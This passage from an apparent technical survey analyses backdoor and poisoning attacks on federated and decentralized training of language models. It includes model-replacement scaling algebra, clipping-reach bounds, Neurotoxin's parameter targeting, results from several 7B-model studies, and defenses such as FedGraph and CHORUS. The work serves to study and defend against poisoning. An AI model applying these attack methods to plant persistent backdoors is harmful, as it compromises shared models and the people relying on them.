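$$b^{*}=\frac{1/K}{1/K+d}=\frac{1}{1+Kd}$$

With $d=1\%$, the backdoor levels off at 91% among 10 clients and at 50% among 100. With $m$ poisoned clients, $m/K$ replaces $1/K$. Under steady erosion, the ceiling depends on the share of clients that are poisoned, and adding documents doesn't raise it once each poisoned client has enough to teach its own copy of the model the backdoor.

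### What survives when models are merged

Work on merging separately trained models tests the second assumption, because averaging their weights amounts to a single federated round with a lot of local training. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned six copies of the language model BERT on movie reviews. Each copy learned a different artificial shortcut, such as letting one special word decide the label. The average of all six did slightly better than the individual copies on the real task, but only about as well as chance on the shortcuts. When two models had learned the same shortcut, their average largely kept it. This fits the argument by Zhao and colleagues that poison from one client fades, while poison spread over many honest clients builds up.

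*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) reports the same pattern for backdoors. Merging a backdoored BERT with clean models weakened the backdoor, and adding more clean models weakened it further.

However, a backdoor's success rate doesn't fall in proportion to the backdoored model's weight in the average. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor designed to activate when someone merges the model with others. It worked 91.67% of the time when two models were averaged and more than 87% of the time with three. Its success rate then fell as more models were added, reaching zero with seven. If success had been proportional to the model's weight, it would have fallen to about 61% with three models and 26% with seven. So the 81% in the table might correspond to a fully working backdoor, and the 15% to no backdoor at all.

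How well a backdoor survives averaging also depends on what tasks the other models were trained for. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), a backdoor in a satellite-image classifier appears to have kept a 100% success rate after averaging with models for other tasks. Adding a clean model for the same task weakened it. Federated learning is closer to the second case, because clients in one run normally train on the same task.

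### Evidence from memorized phrases

Researchers at Google have tested more directly whether the number of exposures or their distribution across clients matters. To study privacy, they planted random five-word phrases in the training data. A memorized phrase resembles a simple backdoor because in both cases a rare opening produces a fixed continuation.

Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning*, planted 90 phrases in a dataset of posts from 392,000 users. They trained a next-word predictor with 1.3 million parameters on this data with each phrase concentrated among a few users, and again after shuffling all posts among users. A phrase counted as memorized if the model ranked its ending above two million random alternatives. The table shows their runs with the largest batches. Each run made 100 passes over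 the data.

| Training method | Phrases concentrated on a few users | Phrases shuffled among users |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, 5,000 users per round | 26 of 90 | 65 of 90 |
| Central training, batches of 256 posts | 51 of 90 | 53 of 90 |

Federated training memorized less only when a phrase was concentrated on a few clients, as we would expect from the account of wasted local steps. With shuffled data it memorized more, which suggests that averaging itself does not dilute rare data. If it did, memorization should have fallen in both columns.

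A run on real phones gave a similar result. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) trained a model of the same size for Gboard over 2,000 rounds, with 20,000 phones in each. They added simulated phones, each of which took part about 1,150 times and held 200 sentences, some or all of them copies of a planted phrase. The last column shows how many of three phrases the researchers could extract from the finished model by giving it the first two words of each.

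| Phones holding the phrase | Copies per phone | Times seen in training | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 3 of 3 |

The model did not learn one phone's phrases after 230,000 exposures, but it learned all three phrases that 16 phones shared after about the same number. With four phones, raising the number of copies from 14 to 200 did not help the model learn the phrases. The server also clipped every update and added random noise, so the result can't be attributed to averaging alone. Chance could also have affected the result, since it comes from three phrases in a single run.

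Both models were tiny. The nearest evidence at a larger size comes from Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, who planted medical records in the fine-tuning data of models with a billion parameters or more. In each of five rounds, three clients made one pass over their own data before averaging. Models usually memorized less in federated training than in central training, but Llama 2 7B memorized slightly more when fully fine-tuned. Bossy and colleagues suggest that this exception arose because they tuned the learning rate separately for each client. Memorization rose with every round, in line with the worked example. But each client had roughly a third of the influence on the average, so the study is a weak test of what happens to one client's poison among 20 or 100. Adapters cut memorization by up to a factor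 of ten, but they also reduced it in central training, so the $K^2$ term can't be the main reason.

### Replacing the whole model

An attacker who controls the whole update can undo the division. Let $X$ be a backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to end up with. Under a plain average of $K$ updates, the attacker needs an update $\Delta_a$ such that

$$X=w_t+\frac{1}{K}\left(\Delta_a+\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}\Delta_k\right)$$

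which gives

$$\Delta_a=K(X-w_t)-\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}\Delta_k\approx K(X-w_t)$$

The equality is arithmetic, but the approximation assumes that the honest updates roughly cancel out, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect as training converges. If they don't cancel, the new model is $X$ plus one round's worth of honest training, which may disturb the backdoor. The honest updates did not cancel in the experiments of *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), where the attacker used a scaling factor between 1 and the number of clients. The factor had to be larger when the clients' data were more similar.

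In the setup of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where the server has its own learning rate, averaging divided each client's update by 100 for both the image and the text model. One attacker that scaled up its update to offset this brought the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% in a single round, though the accuracy then declined. A client that only poisoned its data for one round planted no backdoor.

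The number of poisoned samples hardly matters for this attacker, who can privately train $X$ for as long and on as many copies of the poison as necessary, and needs to participate in only one round. The algebra doesn't involve the number of parameters either, so without a defense, model replacement should work on a language model of any size. The stage of training matters more, because honest updates early in pretraining are large and mostly point the same way, so they are more likely to overwrite whatever the attacker inserts.

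### How far an attacker can reach under norm clipping

Model replacement requires a very long update. If the attacker's target model $X$ is as far from the current model as an honest client's copy, the attacker's update must be $K$ times as long as an honest one, where $K$ is the number of clients averaged in a round. If the server clips the norm of each update to a limit $M$, one client can move a plain average by at most $M/K$ in a round.

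Sun and colleagues tested three limits on the length of each client's update, with 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. After averaging, limits of 3, 5 and 10 let the malicious client shift the model by at most 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the tightest limit rarely affected them. The limit of 3 stopped the attack and the limit of 5 did not, although adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped.

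A cap on each round is not a cap on the whole run. If a share $p$ of all participants is malicious and the server picks $K$ at random, it picks $pK$ attackers per round on average. Each can contribute $M/K$, so over $R$ rounds their combined reach is

$$R\cdot pK\cdot\frac{M}{K}=pRM$$

The reach depends only on the malicious share and the length of the run, because the number of clients per round cancels out. The table gives the reach in multiples of the clipping limit. For phones, it uses a malicious share of 0.01%, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for update poisoning. The 10,000 rounds are an upper figure that Bagdasaryan and colleagues give for common tasks to converge, and 28 is the number of cycles in the Orion-100B trial.

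| Setting | Malicious share | Rounds | Reach, in clipping limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.01% | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Phones | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |
| One hostile node among 20 | 5% | 28 | 1.4 |
| One hostile node among 20 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |

Clipping tightly limits how much one phone can change the model. In the Gboard run, the clipping limit was 0.8, so one phone could shift the average by at most 0.00004. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate that about four million phones were available, so an ordinary phone took part about ten times. In a run with 20 nodes, a hostile node could move the model by more than a full clipped update within 28 rounds, and over a long run clipping would limit it much less than it limits a phone.

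Server momentum can increase how far a poisoned update moves the model. The Gboard server carried 99% of each round's movement into the next, so each update eventually counted $1/(1-0.99)=100$ times. Momentum amplified honest updates by the same factor, so the attacker's share of the total movement stayed the same.

The reach is an upper bound because it assumes that all malicious updates push in the same direction and that honest training doesn't counteract them. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could in principle have moved the model a distance of 10, several times the length of an honest update, in 100 rounds under the clipping limit of 3, but the attack failed. Training on the honest clients' correctly labeled digits probably undid the damage between rounds. If honest training removes a fraction $d$ of the shift in each round, the shift levels off near $pM/d$ however long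 the run lasts, where $p$ is the attacker's share of the average and $M$ is the clipping limit. For a node with a 5% share, the shift levels off near five times the clipping limit if $d$ is 1%, and near half the limit if $d$ is 10%.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that any defense that only filters or bounds updates leaves room for small, persistent ones. Their attacks defeated 13 defenses with at most 4 malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with one. The attacker sees every honest update before choosing its own, which is more than a real attacker is likely to know. Fenaux and colleagues add a second step, in which the server fine-tunes the averaged model on a small clean dataset to remove any small deviations that got through. Their three best combinations of the two steps withstood every attack they tried. The clean dataset was about 4% of the size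 of the training set in one image experiment. An organizer of language-model pretraining could probably supply clean data more easily than a keyboard maker that promises not to collect what people type.

### Which budget to count

The attacker's scarce resource therefore differs from case to case.

| Training and attack | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|
| Averaging after every step, poisoned examples | number of examples, and the gradient steps they are spread over |
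| Many local steps, poison on a few clients | rounds those clients attend, and their share of all clients if honest training erodes the backdoor |
| Many local steps, poison spread over most clients | number of examples, much as in central training |
| Update poisoning, no clipping | attending one round |
| Update poisoning with clipping | share of clients multiplied by the number of rounds |

The third row rests on the shuffled phrases in a model of 1.3 million parameters and is the least certain, but it matters most for groups whose nodes all draw on the same web text. If 250 poisoned documents in that text end up scattered across 20 nodes, the result from centralized training is a reasonable first estimate of their effect. If one hostile node holds all 250, the count alone is a poor guide, because the effect also depends on how many rounds the node joins and how many local steps it takes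 in each.

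## Federated poisoning experiments on billion-parameter models

Since 2024, researchers have poisoned federated fine-tuning of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as the GPT-2 in *Neurotoxin*. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients train on unsafe answers. Three studies from 2026 examined backdoors: the one by Zhao and colleagues, *FedGraph* by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, and *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* by Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. All four studies trained LoRA adapters.

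| Study | Models | Clients | Rounds | Adapter | Clients with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10, with 3 per round; also 50 and 100 | 100 | rank 32 | 30%, malicious |
| Zhao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 7B | 10 | 100 | rank 4 | 10% to 100%, all honest |
| *FedGraph* | Llama 2 7B Chat, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | 10 | 20 in the main text, 10 in the appendix | rank 32, 16.8 million parameters | 10% to 40%, malicious |
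| Biswas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, Qwen3-8B | 16 nodes, no server | 24 | rank 8, about 20 million parameters | one node, malicious |

An adapter's rank is a poor guide to its size, because size also depends on how many of the model's matrices get an adapter. Biswas and colleagues adapted every attention and feed-forward matrix, so their rank-8 adapters are larger than the rank-32 adapters in *FedGraph*.

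None of these studies compared small and large models from the same family, so they can't show whether model size is the reason an attack or defense worked at 7 billion parameters.

### Poison spread over honest clients

Zhao and colleagues ran experiments in which every client was honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned text. The clients fine-tuned the model to answer trivia questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a nonsense string such as "cf", and the success rate was the share of triggered questions that got the attacker's chosen output. The fourth row of the table covers both kinds of trigger, both models and two datasets. The share of all data in the table is calculated as if every client had the same amount of data.

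| Clients with poison | Poison in each one's data | Share of all data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% to 99.5% |

The total amount of poison doesn't explain these results. Two percent spread over all ten clients worked at least as well as 4% on four of them. With one poisoned client, the attack failed even though that client trained on each poisoned example 100 times, once per round. This fits the explanation that a client's copy of the model soon stops learning from more poison, and averaging then dilutes what it has learned. A cleaner test would compare 1% of the data on one client with the same 1% spread over ten.

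Zhao and colleagues also tried to measure the backdoor inside the updates. In each round they took the average update of the affected clients, subtracted the average update of the clean ones, and treated the result as the direction $v$ in which the poison pushes the model. They then compared how far the shared update $\Delta$ moved in that direction with how far it moved in all others:

$$\text{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert \text{proj}_v\,\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta-\text{proj}_v\,\Delta\rVert^2}$$

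The ratio rose early in training, peaked, and then declined slowly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model having learned the backdoor, after which poisoned examples produce only small gradients. The peak came sooner when more clients had poisoned data.

The ratio has a serious flaw, however, as a measure of danger. It peaked when half the clients had poison and fell beyond that, although the attack kept getting stronger. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the shrinking number of clean clients, which makes $v$ harder to estimate. The theory behind the ratio is also incomplete. If the poisoned clients' contributions simply added up, doubling their number would double the movement along $v$ and roughly quadruple the ratio, but the measured rise was close to linear.

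Krum and another defense, FreqFed, kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were poisoned, and lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points. FreqFed splits each update into low- and high-frequency components, groups clients by the low-frequency ones, and averages only the updates from the largest group. A third defense, FoundationFL, adds artificial updates made by the server and then applies a robust rule such as the median. Under FoundationFL, the success rate rose even when most clients were clean.

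Once most clients were poisoned, all three defenses failed. FreqFed's failure is unsurprising, because the largest group then consists of poisoned clients. The clients' data were also similar, which helps any defense that relies on honest updates resembling one another.

### Several malicious clients and defenses that compare updates

Ye and colleagues had three of ten clients train on harmful requests paired with detailed, harmful answers, without a trigger, while the honest clients trained on ordinary chat data. A judge model then rated whether the shared model's answers to harmful requests were safe. With one set of honest data, the share of safe answers fell from 66% to 26% or 11%, depending on where the harmful examples came from. With another, it fell from 43% to 12% or 6%. Scores for general helpfulness barely changed in most of these runs.

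The attack was no weaker with 100 clients than with 50. With 30% of clients malicious, it reduced the safe share from 56% to 11% among 50 clients and from 55% to 9% among 100. We would expect this if the share of malicious clients matters more than their number.

Six robust aggregation rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, did little to help, and none restored safety to near its original level. The abstract gives the largest improvement as 4 percentage points, but the tables include larger ones. Krum raised the safe share by 5 points in one setting, and a rule called DnC gained 15 points on a cruder measure based on refusal phrases.

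Ye and colleagues suggest that the rules failed because training on harmful and ordinary examples has much the same effect: the model learns to answer in detail without refusing. When they compared the clients' updates pairwise, the malicious ones did not form a separate cluster.

Random selection of clients probably contributed. The server picked three of the ten clients per round, so the chance of picking at least two of the three malicious ones was

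$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\cdot 7+1}{\binom{10}{3}}=\frac{22}{120}\approx 18\%$$

Attackers were therefore in the majority in almost one round in five, and a rule that trusts the majority could not have worked in those rounds. This makes the experiment a harsh test of Krum and the median, and some of their failure is due to the number of attackers rather than to the use of language models.

Repairing the finished model worked much better. The server fine-tuned it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and ordinary answers. Where the attack had reduced the share of safe answers to 26%, this raised it to 84% when a separate language model wrote the examples and to 73% when the damaged model wrote them. But as in Souly and colleagues' tests of removing a backdoor, the defender knew which behavior to train against.

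*FedGraph* starts from the opposite observation about malicious updates. Its four malicious clients all pursued the same backdoor, poisoned half their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. Their updates resembled one another more than honest clients' updates did. The defense computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates,

$$\text{sim}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

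and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. A clustering algorithm finds the main group, and clients outside it get no weight in the average.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger. On Llama, a backdoor that made the model insult the user succeeded 44% to 92% of the time with plain averaging and never with FedGraph. On this task, FedGraph caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of the honest ones. FreqFed caught only 23% of the malicious updates and rejected 52% of the honest ones. FLAME, which also clusters updates but then clips them and adds noise, caught 16% and rejected 50%.

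FreqFed's poor result conflicts with its near-perfect result in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and the data may explain why. In *FedGraph*, clients had texts of different lengths, so honest updates varied, while the attackers' updates were tightly grouped. Against a backdoor that needs three trigger words at once, FreqFed caught about 1% of malicious updates and rejected 62% of honest ones, which suggests it often mistook the attackers' updates for the main group. Chen, Zhou and colleagues report no results for FreqFed with evenly spread data, so this explanation is a guess.

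*FedGraph* and Ye and colleagues also disagree about whether malicious updates stand out, possibly in part because the attacks they tested taught different kinds of behavior. The 95.5% detection rate comes from the insult backdoor, which teaches one fixed response, whereas the attackers in Ye and colleagues' experiments taught varied answers to varied requests. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because FedGraph also cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks, which train the model to comply with many different requests, from between 28% and 57% to 21% or less.

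Some results in *FedGraph* need caution:

- **Jailbreaks.** Poisoned models answered harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it, for instance 44% and 48% with one attack on Llama. The poison had weakened refusals in general and hardly worked as a backdoor.
- **Sentiment labels.** With FedGraph switched on, Llama still gave the attacker's label around 40% of the time, with or without the trigger. Ordinary errors may account for most of this, but it contradicts the claim that success was consistently below 10%.
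- **Uneven data.** Chen, Zhou and colleagues write that uneven data makes attacks stronger. Their own figures point the other way: average success was 56% with the most uneven data and 66% with evenly spread data.
- **General performance.** The reported perplexity was about 256,000 with plain averaging and 353 with FedGraph. Both are far too high for a working model of this size on ordinary text, so either training had badly damaged the models or something was wrong with the measurement.

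*FedGraph* also reports a rare test of scaled-up updates on a large model. When attackers multiplied their updates by 2, the model collapsed and kept repeating "2024". Chen, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the scaling attacks from earlier federated research are hard to use on language models. However, the result is weak evidence against model replacement, because their attackers took part in every round and model replacement needs only one round.

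### One attacker among sixteen nodes

Biswas and colleagues studied training without a server. Each of 16 nodes had three neighbors. After some local training, a node averaged its own adapter with those of its neighbors, with equal weight. One malicious node put a trigger word into 600 of its training examples and replaced the answers with a fixed refusal. These examples made up 15% of its data in one dataset and 30% in the other, or about 1% and 2% of the data across all nodes. The node also discarded every adapter it received, so averaging never diluted its backdoor.

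On average, the attacker's three neighbors ended up refusing 48% to 63% of requests containing the trigger, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. With Llama on one dataset, the worst-affected honest node reached 78%, averaged over three runs. Individual runs varied widely. In one Qwen3 setting, the worst-affected node's final rate was 48% in one run and 100% in another. The rates are also coarse because the researchers tested each node on only 20 requests per round.

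Biswas and colleagues compared two ways of filtering adapters. One, AlignIns, compares the updates themselves. It scores each update by its direction and by how often its largest coordinates have the same sign as most other clients', and rejects updates whose scores are far from the median. AlignIns was designed for a central server, and Biswas and colleagues adapted it so that each node could apply it to its neighbors' updates.

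In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, AlignIns kept the attack's success below 1.2%, about as low as a perfect filter would. In the fourth, the attack's success averaged 23% because the filter failed in one of the three runs and left an honest node fully backdoored. AlignIns also rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters. Comparing all 16 nodes still gave a false rejection rate of 48% in the first round, so the small neighborhoods don't fully explain these rejections. AlignIns rejects anything more than one standard deviation from the median, a cutoff that some honest adapter will nearly always exceed. A looser cutoff might do better, but Biswas and colleagues kept the default.

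### Testing what an adapter does

The other filter, CHORUS, ignores the parameters and tests the behavior of each adapter. It needs no knowledge of the attacker's trigger.

The first test measures how readily an adapter copies a refusal. The receiving node writes a prompt with three examples, one of which pairs a question containing a random word, such as "Placid", with a refusal. The prompt ends with a new question containing the same word. If the adapter refuses more than 25% of 30 such prompts, the node votes to reject it, and a majority vote among the nodes that received the adapter decides whether it is rejected. In a separate test with the word "the", a backdoored adapter refused 60% of the prompts and a clean one 7%. The test therefore detects a general readiness to refuse that comes with the backdoor, rather than the trigger itself.

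The second test looks for a memorized sentence. The node replaces the refusal in the prompt with a helpful answer and collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing anyway. For each phrase $y$, it measures how much more likely an adapter $\theta$ is to produce $y$ after seeing it in an example:

$$\Delta(\theta,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid\text{shown})-\log p_\theta(y\mid\text{not shown})\big]$$

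where $|y|$ is the length of the phrase in tokens and the average is over 30 prompts. An ordinary adapter becomes much more likely to produce an unfamiliar sentence once it has seen it. An adapter that has memorized the sentence hardly changes. The node therefore rejects an adapter if its $\Delta$ is less than a tenth of the node's own. In one example, the attacker's refusal scored 1.07 on the receiver's adapter and −0.08 on the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. Across the runs examined, the attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and the honest nodes' never fell below 0.110.

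In the main Llama setting, each test alone caught about nine in ten of the attacker's adapters. Together they caught all of them, both there and in the other three settings. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters and kept the attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbors at or below 2.2%. Another attacker knew the random words and trained its adapter to pass the first test. By round 15, the first test alone would have readmitted it, but the second still caught it.

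All of this evidence concerns backdoors that end in a fixed refusal. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code gives it no single sentence to memorize, and one that makes it comply with harmful requests doesn't produce refusals, so CHORUS would need different tests for them. Training with CHORUS took 3.0 to 4.1 times as long because nodes have to generate text with every adapter they receive. Since nodes must run one another's adapters separately, they can't hide individual updates with secure aggregation.

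### Why one attacker succeeds in some experiments and fails in others

A single poisoned client had almost no effect in one of these studies and a large effect in another. The table gives results with no defense in place. The *FedGraph* results are for the backdoor that makes the model insult the user.

| Study | Weight in each average | Poison in the client's data | Learning rate | Success rate |
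|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1/10 | 10% | 0.00002 | under 1% |
| *FedGraph* | 1/10, update scaled by 1.2 | 50% | 0.0002 | 0% to 37%, average 10% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 1/4 for each neighbor | 15% or 30% | 0.0002 | 48% to 63%, average over neighbors |

In *FedGraph*, the average attack success rate rose from 10% with one attacker to 16% with two, 38% with three and 68% with four. Individual results were noisier, with one attack succeeding 36% of the time with two attackers but 4% with three.

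Persistence is the most likely reason for the high rates of Biswas and colleagues. A client in ordinary federated averaging starts each round from the shared model, which honest clients have just pulled back toward clean behavior. Their attacker never did. Suppose its adapter is always fully backdoored ($b=1$), honest nodes start clean ($b=0$), and honest training doesn't affect the backdoor. Averaging between honest nodes only moves the backdoor around, so their mean $\bar b$ rises only through the attacker's three neighbors:

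$$\bar b_{t+1}-\bar b_t=\frac{3}{15}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\,(1-b_{\text{neighbors}})\le 0.05\,(1-\bar b_t)$$

The inequality holds because the neighbors have more of the backdoor than the average honest node. So after $t$ rounds, $\bar b$ is at most $1-0.95^t$, which is 46% after 12 rounds and 71% after 24.

With a server and ten clients, an attacker that ignored the shared model in the same way would bring it to $1-0.9^t$, or 72% after 12 rounds. So the network gives the attacker no advantage over the group as a whole. It concentrates the damage on a few neighbors, and Biswas and colleagues report the average for those neighbors. They also tested an attacker that merges the adapters it receives, but they report its effect on neighbors only with CHORUS switched on, so the size of the persistence effect is unknown.

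The length of training may matter as much. With Llama on one dataset, the neighbors' success rate stayed close to normal for ten to twelve rounds and then climbed steeply. A slow, steady change in parameters could produce this delay, because a model's behavior can change abruptly once its weights have moved far enough, as in the experiments on merged models. Twelve rounds were 300 local steps in that setting. Clients in *FedGraph* took at most 15 steps per round, which is 150 steps over 10 rounds or 300 over 20. Some of the single-attacker runs may have ended too early for the backdoor to appear. The batches differed in size, though, so steps are only a rough basis for comparison.

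Clients in the study by Zhao and colleagues made 100 passes over their data, so too little training can't explain the failure there. The learning rate was a tenth of the rate in the other two studies, and the poisoned client followed the training protocol, so it started every round from the shared model.

Success rates did not consistently rise or fall with adapter rank. They were lowest at rank 4, higher at rank 32 and highest at rank 8. The part of a backdoor that depends on both adapter matrices shrinks by a factor of 16 when a node averages four adapters, compared with a factor of 100 when a server averages ten. The smaller reduction favors the attacker in the study by Biswas and colleagues, but none of these studies varied the rank while keeping the rest of the setup fixed.

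The attack's success also depends on the trigger and the target behavior. With one attacker in *FedGraph*, the trigger that combines three words succeeded 37% of the time, while three of the other four triggers never worked. A fixed refusal is probably easy to teach, because chat models already refuse some requests and the attacker only has to link that behavior to a new word.

An attack can also exploit what honest clients contribute. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker tries to make the shared model reveal secrets from other clients' training data, which the attacker has never seen. With plain averaging, one malicious client among ten achieved an extraction rate of 83% to 100% on every model tested. Honest training normally works against a backdoor, but in this attack it supplies the information the attacker wants. One malicious client in ten can therefore do harm, even though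 one poisoned client failed in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

### Training with the model split between participants

Results about averaging don't carry over directly to pipeline-parallel training, in which each participant holds only some layers and passes its output to the next. A malicious participant can alter its own layers or corrupt the signals it passes on, and nobody else has a complete model to compare with. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters for 5,000 steps while attackers tried to disrupt training. Their defense places trusted computers between the stages and flags signals that differ too much from a running average. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, corrupted signals raised the validation loss from 3.8 to as much as 11.8, and the defense kept it below 4.0. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the defense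 caught only 69% of attackers, but the loss was only 0.05 higher than in a clean run. These attacks were untargeted, and a backdoor need not affect the loss at all. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a 1-billion-parameter model into four stages and gave the attacker one of the middle ones. The attacker never saw the model's input or output text, yet its trigger reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of such requests.

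### Pretraining remains untested

Nearly all the federated experiments on large models fine-tuned small adapters with a few clients. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) is a partial exception because it includes full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B and adapters of rank 1,024. But there the server itself plants the backdoor, so the attack isn't diluted as a lone client's update would be. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) classifies text using models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, which were also already pretrained.

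There seems to be no published poisoning test of federated pretraining above 1 billion parameters, although new work is appearing quickly. In September 2025, *Go With The Flow*, a paper on training with unreliable nodes, still called research on training language models with dishonest nodes "non-existent". Dolatabadi and colleagues have since come closest, but their attackers corrupted signals between layers, and their convergence analysis assumes that nodes average their gradients honestly. In one run with 0.6 billion parameters, they replaced plain averaging with Krum, and the model still trained normally. This suggests that Krum is compatible with early pretraining at this size, but it doesn't show that Krum would stop an attack on the averaging step.

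The missing test matters because people already pretrain models this way. *DiLoCo* (2023) describes a method where nodes train separately for many steps and then average their changes. It is equivalent to federated averaging if the averaged change is applied with plain stochastic gradient descent, though momentum gave better results. By late 2025, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), researchers had used such methods to pretrain models with up to 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a much larger model, has since been pretrained this way.

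Decentralized reinforcement learning needs separate tests. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), nodes share only the text their models generate, and each node updates its own model. A malicious node can poison that text, but Krum and norm clipping can't defend against this because they act on shared model updates.

The fine-tuning results are also a poor guide to how much poison pretraining would need. In most settings of these federated backdoor experiments, poison made up about 1% to 20% of the clients' combined data. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, 250 documents made up 0.00016%, roughly 6,000 to 125,000 times less. If one of 20 nodes held so few poisoned documents, their effect might vanish in the averaging or build up over hundreds of rounds. An experiment on a model with a few billion parameters could test this by placing the same 250 documents first on one node and then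 across all of them.

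## Do backdoors last longer in larger models and longer runs?

In most of the federated experiments on large models, the attacker stayed active until training ended. Real attackers may not get that long. A phone takes part in only a few rounds, an organizer can expel a suspicious node, and developers usually keep training a model after pretraining. The backdoor then has to survive without further poison. Larger models may retain more of what they learn, but longer runs give honest clients more time to overwrite the backdoor.

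### Why honest updates erase a backdoor

Honest clients don't know that the backdoor exists, so they can't train against it. They weaken it by accident, when they move parameters that it relies on. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe a single step of this process. Let $L_{bd}$ be the model's error in producing the attacker's output when the trigger is present, and $G_{bd}$ the gradient of that error. A clean training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta G_{cl}$, where $G_{cl}$ is the gradient on clean data. To a first approximation,

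$$L_{bd}^{\text{new}} \approx L_{bd}^{\text{old}} - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the error rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

Clean steps can also weaken a backdoor when the two gradients are unrelated. Once a backdoor is well planted, the parameters are near a minimum of the backdoor error, where $G_{bd}$ is close to zero. Moving the parameters by $\delta$ then raises that error by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the error's matrix of second derivatives. If clean training shifts each parameter at random with variance $\sigma^2$, the average rise is $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace of $H$ (the sum of its diagonal entries). A backdoor in a flat region, where the trace is small, should therefore last longer.

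Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured this trace for two attacks on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It was 2,331 for a backdoor that lasted 116 rounds and 668 for one that lasted 405. In a tweet classifier, the backdoor with the lower trace also lasted longer. These four backdoors fit the formula but are too few to confirm it. Neither formula predicts an effect of model size, so experiments are needed to find out whether size changes the gradients or the curvature.

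### Neurotoxin and rarely changed parameters

A few parameters usually account for most of an honest update's length. The Neurotoxin attack plants the backdoor only in the other parameters, where honest clients are less likely to overwrite it.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which its success rate stays above 50%. In their text, the lifespan ends at the first round below that threshold, but in their formula it ends at the last round above it. The two definitions can give widely different results if the success rate fluctuates.

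The best-known Neurotoxin result comes from an LSTM trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts. After 40 rounds of attack, an ordinary backdoor had a lifespan of 11 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor had one of 67. The ordinary backdoor was completely gone after 24 rounds, while the Neurotoxin backdoor still had some success after 170. The table gives lifespans for three sets of trigger phrases, with the ordinary attack first and Neurotoxin second.

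| Trigger set | 40 attacked rounds | 60 attacked rounds | 80 attacked rounds | 100 attacked rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| Second | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Third | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

The well-known figures come from the settings in the table where the ordinary attack does worst. Attacking for 100 rounds instead of 40 made the ordinary backdoor last five to nine times as long, and with the third trigger set it then lasted almost as long as Neurotoxin's. The number of attack rounds therefore matters about as much as which parameters the attacker changes.

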